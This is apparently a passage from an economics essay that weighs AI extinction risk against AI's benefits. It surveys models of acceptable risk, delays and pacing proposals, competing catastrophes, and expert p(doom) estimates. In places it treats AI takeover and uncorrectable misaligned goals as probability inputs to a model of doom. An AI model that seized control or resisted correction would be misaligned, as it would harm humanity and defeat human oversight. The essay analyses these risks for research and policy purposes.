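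People today have 6 units of utility, and under log utility each tenfold rise in consumption adds another 2.3, without limit. A large enough gain can therefore justify almost any gamble, which Jones found unappealing.

Longer lives change the result because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. Jones discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and deaths at 1 percent a year bring the total to 2 percent. A constant level of welfare is then worth 50 times its annual value. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 percent and raises the multiple to 67, a third more. People would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction for that gain even if AI added nothing to their consumption. This effect accounts for most of the 29 percent and 26.5 percent in the table.

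Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones reduced discounting to almost nothing, the largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption with η at 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 91 percent, because everyone in that long future would live longer. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster permanently. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, he found that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

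His model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. As he noted, many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far lower limits with a similar method. They study "transformative AI", meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can, and assume that it will speed up growth dramatically only if people hand over the important decisions to it. Catastrophe can then happen in two ways. The AI's goals may conflict with human welfare from the start, or they may be good at first but go wrong later in a system that resists correction. If p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong and p₄ that it can't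 be corrected, the probability of doom is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50 percent, the result is about 19 percent. Doom here means extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the welfare calculations treat both as extinction.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should do. Consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and, in their main case, by 30 percent with one. They discount the future at 3 percent. With η at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner should accept at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction. Certain extinction would be acceptable only if it were at least 196 years away. If the danger grew steadily with consumption, the planner should never build the AI.

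Their limit with η at 2 is about 0.001 percent, thousands of times lower than Jones's. Most of the difference comes from how they value life. They set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as though an American could live on roughly a dollar a year. People that far above subsistence are so close to the ceiling on utility that they have almost nothing left to gain. The third column below shows the implied value of a year of life, and the last column repeats the calculation with Jones's value of 6.

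| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable immediate risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Largest acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Valuing a year of life at 430 years of consumption puts it at about $17 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones derived from the value of a statistical life. Weitzman's and Lashkari's doubts about treating extinction as the sum of individual deaths might support a value higher than Jones's, but that argument is separate from the one about risk aversion. With Jones's value, the planner would still reject some of the risks that well-known AI researchers consider plausible, but would accept a risk of 1 percent.

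One of their conclusions depends much less on this choice. If nobody can stop AI but people can pay to make it safe, a planner with log utility should be willing to give up at least about 70 percent of consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. In the main case the figure is 87.5 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year makes the future so valuable that avoiding a 10 percent chance of losing it is worth cutting consumption to an eighth. Even after that cut, such growth would return consumption to today's level in about seven years. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80 percent. Like Jones's simplest spending estimate, the calculation assumes that the money removes the risk completely.

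The exception to their caution is unbounded utility, where η is 1 or less. With η at 0.7 and growth of 30 percent, the future with AI is infinitely valuable in their model, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. This is the dismal theorem in reverse, with unlimited gains instead of unlimited losses. Pindyck's objection to letting the choice of utility function determine policy applies here too. Even so, Growiec and Prettner's planner with log utility would spend heavily to reduce the risk.

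### The case for moving quickly

The strongest argument for speed is that people are dying now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises average life expectancy when

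(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom's main question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In his model, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it lowers the risk by more than the yearly death rate times the chance that a launch would succeed. If the death rate is constant and people have 40 years left to live on average, 2.5 percent die each year. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, waiting is worthwhile only while it cuts the risk by more than about 2 percentage points a year.

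The best delay in his results is usually less than ten years. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of safety progress, because a long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast and pointless when it is very slow. When the initial risk is low, he recommends launching as soon as possible unless safety is improving exceptionally fast. Discounting future years of life lengthens the best delay. Under many of his assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly ("swift to harbor") and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("slow to berth").

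A death rate of 2.5 percent overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. At that rate, a one-year delay is justified if it cuts a 20 percent risk of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points, a much easier target than a 2.5 percent rate would set.

Critics have objected mostly to the moral premise. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote its results in favour of acceleration, although the calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. One respondent conceded that the paper takes only one moral view, possibly one part of a more plausible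 one. The choice of view matters because the 97 percent limit falls if future generations count for anything.

An older analysis, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Safety techniques might then fail to reduce the total risk, because such actors could respond to safer AI by launching it earlier.

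### What must a short delay achieve?

Jones's second model can be used to calculate the cost of a short delay, though he did not do so himself. Suppose everyone postpones AI for two years and consumption grows at 2 percent a year in the meantime. If the launch succeeds, consumption in every later year will be about 15 percent lower than without the delay. In return, the two years of work remove some of the one-time risk of extinction.

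The table shows the break-even probability. The two-year delay is worthwhile if the risk from an immediate launch is higher than this. The last row instead uses Bostrom's view, which counts only people alive today, 1.5 percent of whom would die during the delay, and assumes that AI ends almost all deaths.

| What AI offers | Delay removes all of the risk | Half | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
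| 10% growth, η = 2 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 10% growth and half the deaths, η = 2 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 9.5% |
| 10% growth, log utility | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 11% |
| 10% growth and half the deaths, log utility | 2.2% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 17% |
| An end to almost all deaths | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 13% |

The figures are roughly half as large for a one-year delay. The first column also gives the largest reduction in risk that a two-year delay needs to achieve, between 0.4 and 2.2 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller when the initial risk is higher, because the delay also gives everyone two more years of life before they face that risk.

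A delay can be justified at a much lower probability of catastrophe than a permanent ban can. In Jones's model, with η at 2 and deaths halved, a permanent ban is worthwhile only if the risk is above 29 percent, while a two-year delay that removes a quarter of the risk is worthwhile at 4.6 percent. The delay gives up only two years of the benefits, so even someone confident that AI is worth building may want to wait.

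How much of the risk a delay would remove is as uncertain as the risk itself. The table also assumes that the whole world waits and that the danger comes all at once. If people learn about the danger gradually, they can adjust their speed as they go. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a developer that is more eager than society to expand a possibly dangerous technology when expansion can't be undone. In their model, people learn about the danger both by expanding the technology, which is risky, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits.

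They show that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, is the best rule for the worst case. The developer is free to go slower than the cap. It usually does so because it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping, and slowing for either reason is good for society too. The cap also works when the regulator doesn't know what the developer knows, and it is the only such rule that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But the model has only one developer, so it leaves out competition, and it doesn't give a probability at which a limit becomes worthwhile.

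### The 2026 proposals

In 2026, calls to slow down came from inside the AI industry. Employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on companies to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). Anthropic is one of the companies that would have to slow down.

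He proposed pacing AI development without halting it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outside evaluators would first work inside each company with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. He warned that misaligned AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to twelve months. He also argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment.

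We can compare that claim with the table if we read "seriously wrong" as extinction. Growiec and Prettner put Amodei's publicly stated estimate of doom at 10 to 25 percent. At 10 percent, a two-year delay that removes a quarter of the risk is worthwhile in every row. If it removes only a tenth, it is worthwhile only in the two rows with η at 2. At 0.38 percent, the estimate they attribute to a group of skilled forecasters, a two-year delay is worthwhile in almost no case, even if it removes all of the risk. The dispute over pacing is therefore partly about the probability, as Pindyck would have expected, and partly about how much a year of delay reduces the risk.

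On November 30, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposed for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, although their result depends on the regulator revising that cap as evidence arrives.

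Some critics think a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

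A longer delay gives up more of AI's benefits, but in Jones's model it can still be worthwhile. A ten-year delay that removed all the risk would be justified if the risk were above 1.6 percent when η is 2 and AI only speeds up growth, or above about 10 percent with log utility and AI that also halves deaths. Someone who believes that the danger is 25 percent and that ten years would remove most of it should therefore support Lifland's longer slowdown under any of these assumptions. The model assumes, however, that the same AI, with the same benefits, would still be available after ten years.

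Opponents of a slowdown emphasize drawbacks that Jones's model leaves out. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and preserve American dominance. Amodei shares part of Trump's concern. He says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. In the passage Lifland quotes from the second essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first and partly because of AI's benefits.

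Competition affects the calculation mainly by changing how much of the risk a delay removes. If American companies wait two years while Chinese companies launch an equally dangerous system on the original schedule, the delay removes almost none of the risk, and no probability of catastrophe in the table would justify it. The delay could even raise the risk if the Chinese companies are less careful. If they are more than two years behind, American companies can use the time without losing their lead, and most of the benefit remains. Opponents who cite the race are therefore disputing how much a slowdown would help, and need not think the danger from AI is small. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

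Waiting also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is high relative to all other dangers combined, and tends to raise it otherwise.

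## Does the case weaken when other catastrophes also threaten?

Pindyck thought a near-existential threat was worth insuring against if the insurance was cheap enough, but he noted that governments face several such threats at once. Besides a climate catastrophe, he named nuclear or biological terrorism far worse than the attacks of September 2001, a highly contagious virus, and environmental disasters unrelated to greenhouse gases. Any of these could be as likely as a climate catastrophe, and could come sooner and with less warning.

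Suppose people would give up 10 percent of GDP to avert a climate catastrophe if they faced no other threat. If 10 percent is enough to avert it, they should pay. Now suppose they face twelve threats, each worth 10 percent of GDP to avert when taken alone. Paying that much for each would take 120 percent of GDP, which is impossible. Pindyck concluded that people must be willing to pay less to avert each threat when they consider all twelve together.

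Pindyck described two opposing effects of other threats. They make people poorer in the future, on average, so a further loss would hurt more and averting it is worth more. But paying to avert them leaves less money for averting a climate catastrophe. Pindyck called this second effect the "income effect" and expected it to outweigh the first unless the threats were few, so he thought other catastrophes made climate insurance harder to justify. The first effect comes from threats that people leave alone, though, and the second from threats they pay to avert, so the balance depends on what people do about the other threats.

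### Two threats

Martin and Pindyck (2015) separated the two effects with a small example in *Averting Catastrophes*. Two catastrophes will certainly happen at the same future date unless people avert them, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and at that date. Consumption today is 1, η is 2 and there is no discounting, so welfare is −1/C today plus −1/C later.

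| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting both catastrophes is better than averting neither, but averting exactly one is best. Each passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because people would pay 40 percent of consumption to avert it while the other still threatens. Once they have paid to avert one, averting the other is worth only 33 percent of what they have left, which is less than the cost. Averting both is therefore worth 60 percent of consumption, rather than the 80 percent that adding the two separate values would suggest.

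Averting one catastrophe would also be worth 33 percent if the other had never existed. The second threat raises that value to 40 percent, and averting the second threat brings it back to 33.

### Choosing among many

Martin and Pindyck's full model has several types of catastrophe that strike at random, each with its own average frequency. A catastrophe permanently cuts consumption by a random fraction, and the same type can strike again. For each type, w is the share of consumption that people would give up forever to avert it while the other threats remain, and τ is the permanent tax that would pay for averting it. They convert both into units of utility:

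B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of threats to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

They summarize the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply." With η at 2, a threat that society would give up 10 percent of consumption to avert has a B of 0.11. Twelve such threats have a total B of 1.33, which corresponds to giving up 57 percent of consumption, rather than the 120 percent reached by adding the twelve percentages.

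In one of their examples, averting threat X is worth 50 percent of consumption and costs 33 percent. Averting Y or Z is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent.

| Threats averted | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| X | 1.33 |
| Y | 1.28 |
| X and Y | 1.39 |
| Y and Z | 1.41 |
| All three | 1.37 |

A government that could avert only one threat should choose X. If it then considered averting more threats one at a time, it would add Y and stop, because also averting Z would make things worse. But the best choice is to avert Y and Z and not X. There is no general shortcut, so a government has to compare every combination.

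Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven real threats, using rough numbers. With η at 2, averting a climate catastrophe is worth 4.8 percent of consumption and costs 4 percent, so it would be worth doing if climate were the only threat. But the best policy averts pandemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, and leaves out climate and earthquakes. Climate's ratio of B to K is about 1.2, which is below the rule's threshold of 1 plus the total B of the threats already averted, or about 1.45.

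With η at 4, climate is worth 18 percent and joins the list, while bioterrorism and storms drop out. This happens because climate catastrophes, though rare in the model, can destroy most of consumption, and higher risk aversion gives those severe cases much more weight. The model has no cap on marginal utility, so expected welfare is finite only if the distribution of losses is not too fat-tailed. With η at 5, the climate distribution would already be too fat-tailed.

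The inputs for several of the threats are guesses. One author had put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years at about 50 percent and others at about 5 percent, and Martin and Pindyck used roughly the average of the implied yearly rates. They called the numbers speculative, and the example shows how the rule works better than it shows which threats to avert.

### Why a threat drops out

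Climate fails for the same reason as the second catastrophe in the simple example. If it were the only threat, averting it would be worth 3.3 percent of consumption under the same formulas, less than the 4 percent cost. It passes its own test only because that test assumes the other six threats remain, and the best policy removes most of them.

This holds generally in their model, although they do not put it this way. People who pay to avert a threat end up in a world without that threat, but somewhat poorer. With constant relative risk aversion, they would pay the same share of their consumption to avert the next threat whether they are rich or poor. That share is therefore the same as if the averted threats had never existed, and any threats left unaverted raise it. So if averting a threat would be worthwhile when it is the only one, it remains worthwhile however many others there are.

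That is more encouraging than Pindyck's 2010 conclusion, but it depends on Martin and Pindyck's assumption that averting a threat costs a fixed share of remaining consumption. If it costs a fixed number of dollars instead, the income effect returns. The five programs in their preferred set take about 11 percent of consumption, so a sixth program's dollar cost would be about 13 percent larger as a share of what remains than as a share of the original total. The cost of safety research or inspections may be closer to a fixed dollar amount.

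### Catastrophes that kill

All of these catastrophes reduce consumption, but the AI risks that Jones studied would kill people. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) adds deaths to the model and assumes that the value of a statistical life is seven times lifetime consumption. With η at 2, a death is as bad as losing 87.5 percent of one's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5 percent of the population is as bad as a 26 percent cut in everyone's consumption.

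In a model where both pandemics and severe recessions threaten, averting pandemics is worth about 10 percent of consumption. This assumes relative risk aversion (η) of 3 and a pandemic about every 50 years that kills 4 percent of people on average. About 40 percent of that value would disappear if there were no risk of recessions. The rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer works, because some people die while others keep their consumption, so a government has to calculate welfare separately for each policy.

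Martin and Pindyck also warned that multiplying a value of life based on choices about small risks by a whole population overstates what society could pay to save everyone. This applies to Jones's estimates too. At Martin and Pindyck's value of life, the US population is worth about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. But even with a value of life of only two or three times lifetime consumption, averting pandemics was worth 4 to 9 percent of consumption.

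Averting extinction from AI is also worth less if other dangers might kill the same people anyway. Jones would include these competing risks in the discount factor β. If there were an even chance that something else would kill everyone before the AI danger arrived, surviving AI would be worth half as much. Jones expected the effect to be minor if the other risks are small. The estimates that Shulman and Thornley used, 3 percent per century for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, support him. Even if every such event killed everyone, these risks would lower the value of surviving AI by only about 2 percent, given Jones's 1 percent discount rate and 30 remaining years of life.

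Disasters that leave people alive but poorer are harder to judge, because models differ on how poverty affects the value of preventing deaths. In Jones's model, a poorer life is less worth living, so this prospect weakens the case for preventing extinction. With the formula from his earlier work on growth, 7 − 1/C, a future in which people consume a fifth less is worth about 4 percent less. But Martin and Pindyck value a death at a fixed multiple of consumption, and each unit of consumption matters more to poorer people. With η at 2, the same fall in consumption raises the weight given to a death by 25 percent.

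Data on how people value their own safety favour Martin and Pindyck's version. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that the value of a statistical life rises by only 0.5 to 0.6 percent when income rises by 1 percent, so this value falls fairly slowly as people get poorer. But they also note that such a weak response is inconsistent with the usual theory when η is above 1. The direction of the effect is therefore unsettled for extinction, though its size is modest in both versions.

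### When AI changes the other risks

The threats considered so far are independent of each other, but AI and pandemics may not be. Jones's example of AI misuse is a data centre full of expert-level AI systems that invents a virus ten times deadlier and more contagious than smallpox. Such an outbreak would be both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic, so an analyst who estimates the two risks separately and adds them may count it twice.

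Martin and Pindyck's 2015 model covers policies that reduce two threats. If a policy removes a fraction p of a threat, its benefit is p × B, and the benefits for the two threats add. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule against helping users design pathogens removed 5 percent of the pandemic risk in the model's list of seven threats. The B for pandemics is 0.189 when η is 2, so this effect would be worth about 0.9 percent of consumption, or roughly $175 billion a year in the United States. That is more than the $100 billion a year that Jones considered easy to justify for AI safety, before counting any reduction in the risk of losing control of AI.

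A slowdown could also raise pandemic risk by postponing any help that advanced AI gave against pandemics, such as faster vaccine development. If it left pandemic risk 5 percent higher, the same calculation would give a loss of about 0.9 percent of consumption for as long as the difference lasted. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect. A policy that targets the dangerous uses of AI can reduce pandemic risk without delaying that help, but a general slowdown cannot.

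### AI's place in the budget

At the amounts governments might realistically spend, the competition between threats hardly matters. Jones's $100 billion a year and Shulman and Thornley's whole package of $40 billion a year together come to less than half a percent of US GDP. With η at 2, giving that up raises the value of each remaining dollar by about 1 percent. Martin and Pindyck find that the ordinary test of whether benefits exceed costs works when projects are small and not too numerous. With log utility, it works at any scale, as long as costs are shares of consumption.

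However, many small programs can add up to a large one. Martin and Pindyck consider a long list of identical threats. Averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. With η at 2, a government should avert only 17 of them, even though averting the next would be worth the cost if considered alone. Averting those 17 would take about 23 percent of consumption. With η at 4, the government should avert only six.

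Larger programs do compete, so spending on either AI safety or other catastrophes makes the other harder to justify. If people gave up 11 percent of consumption for the five programs on Martin and Pindyck's list, the break-even risk of extinction in Jones's corrected model would rise from about 2.4 percent to about 3 percent. In that model, a 10 percent risk would justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP on AI safety. That spending would make each remaining dollar worth about 41 percent more, so a pandemic program would have to do about 41 percent more good per dollar to be worthwhile.

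With a budget that tight, AI would not come first merely because it was the worst threat. In the three-threat example, X dropped out even though it was the most valuable to avert. AI's priority would also depend on the cost and effectiveness of safety spending. Even so, raising the break-even risk from 2.4 to 3 percent would change the decision only for people whose estimates fall between those two numbers. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner cite from skilled forecasters and from Amodei are both far outside that range.

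## How far apart are estimates of AI catastrophe?

The 0.38 percent that Growiec and Prettner attribute to skilled forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. From June to October, the participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other, which the institute offered money for doing successfully.

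The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and three quarters of them gave 1 percent or less. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but the experts disagreed more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower one. Among all participants, leaving out seven who answered zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37 percent.

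The experts' estimates span most of the range that matters for policy. In the calculations based on Jones's growth model, a two-year delay that removes a quarter of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold of 1.3 to 8 percent, depending on the benefits AI offers. All of these thresholds fall within the middle half of the experts' answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about catastrophes, which it defined as events that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 12 percent among AI experts and 2.1 percent among superforecasters. These figures include extinction, so the experts thought most of the risk came from disasters that leave survivors. For all causes together, the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 20 percent for catastrophe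 and 6 percent for extinction among experts, and 9 percent and 1 percent among superforecasters. Among individual causes, the groups were furthest apart in percentage points on AI and closest on nuclear war.

All of these forecasts date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it did a month after the tournament ended.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no end date and covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. In October 2023, the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public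 Event* (2026).

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The Hungarian press article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10 percent and the mean had risen to 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

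The doubling of the median probably overstates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a small share of them change their answers. If slightly fewer respondents had chosen 10 percent or more, the combined median would have stayed below 10. The mean rose by only about an eighth.

The means are far above the medians because some researchers gave very high answers. Answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0 to 100 percent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). An advocate can therefore claim almost twice the risk by quoting the 2024 mean instead of the median.

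*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* also reports that the typical answer to the same question from 241 AI models, built by 33 developers, matches the newer human median. Allowing the models more reasoning barely changed it. This is weak support for the figure, because the models were trained on text that includes published surveys and the debate about them.

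### Shorter deadlines and smaller disasters

Several more recent estimates cover only the next few years. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of those risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10 percent. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* adds that the forecast assumes no further safeguards. The financial threshold is low compared with the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States, which is 160 times as high. The economic damage that Amodei warned of within a year would exceed the threshold.

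Other estimates come from individuals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems follow human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares his figure with two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent but gave no timeframe in the cited interview. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

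| Who | When asked | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | Median 12% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | Median 2.1% |
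| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI risk experts | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
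| Irving | 2026 | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Williams | September 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | Within three years | 70% |

The table lists 10 percent several times, with a different meaning each time. For Hubinger it is the chance that everyone is dead in ten years, and for the risk experts it could be the chance of a very expensive cyberattack.

### Different questions

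People in the AI industry often give their estimates as "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others use it more broadly. This makes it easy to compare estimates wrongly. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the 2022 results, compares the superforecasters' 1 percent for extinction from all causes with Toby Ord's 16 percent and concludes that Ord's figure is 16 times as high. But Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent collapse that people survive. The post's author gave his own estimate of 33 percent for extinction from AI alone.

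Time frames also get lost when estimates are reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says Hubinger's estimate covers "the next decade", but the summary at the top of the article says "this decade", which would end about six years sooner. An undated estimate also needs a time frame before anyone can use it in a cost-benefit calculation. Jones cited the AI Impacts medians of 5 or 10 percent, then adopted 1 percent over two decades as a reasonable benchmark, without a formula connecting the two.

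Estimates of extinction risk can depend on the format of the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower, according to a comment on the announcement. An employee of the institute replied that the effect should be smaller for experts, who probably had firmer views, and for superforecasters, who were probably more used to probabilities, though nobody in the discussion knew how much smaller.

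### Disagreement about when capable AI arrives

Estimates of AI extinction risk over the next decade depend heavily on how likely people think very capable AI is to arrive by then. Suppose two people agree that such AI would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived. One puts the chance that it arrives within ten years at 60 percent, and the other at 10 percent. Their estimates of extinction within ten years are then 12 percent and 2 percent. If both are 90 percent sure that it will arrive by 2100, both estimate an 18 percent chance of extinction by then.

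Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary enough to produce gaps of this size. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts for transformative AI that run from 2027 to 2047, with the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, at 2032 as of April 2026. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the latest one.

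Those dates also depend on the wording of the question. In the latest round, the researchers gave 2098 as the date when every occupation could be automated, 56 years later than their answer about tasks, though the two milestones sound much alike. In 2023 the difference was 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such differences as an effect of framing, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. A ten-year risk estimate derived from these surveys could be high or low depending on which of the two questions it uses.

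### Disagreement about what follows

Timing explains much less of the disagreement among estimates that run to 2100. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. Yet the concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by that date was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent.

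Growiec and Prettner's formula for the probability of doom, p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, shows how such a gap can arise. Both sides might put p₁, the chance that transformative AI arrives, at 90 percent. The other three probabilities are for a takeover, goals that are wrong from the start, and goals that go wrong later and can't be corrected. Someone who puts each of these three at 40 percent gets a 23 percent chance of doom, while someone who puts each at 3 percent gets 0.16 percent. The results differ by a factor of more than 140, though each of the three inputs differs by a factor of only 13, because the formula multiplies the probabilities.

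The two groups nearly agreed when they considered a longer period and a broader outcome. Asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. So the skeptics also saw a substantial risk, but they thought a catastrophe would probably take much longer than the concerned group expected, giving people more time to respond, and that it might be less complete.

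Some of the disagreement seems to come from outlooks that have little to do with AI. In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. People who expect complicated disasters to happen will interpret the same evidence about AI differently from people who expect societies to muddle through as they usually have.

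### Who answers

The remaining gap in estimates comes partly from who joined the tournament and who stayed. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction from AI. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating the end of the world are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, while for superforecasters a forecasting tournament is a normal hobby.

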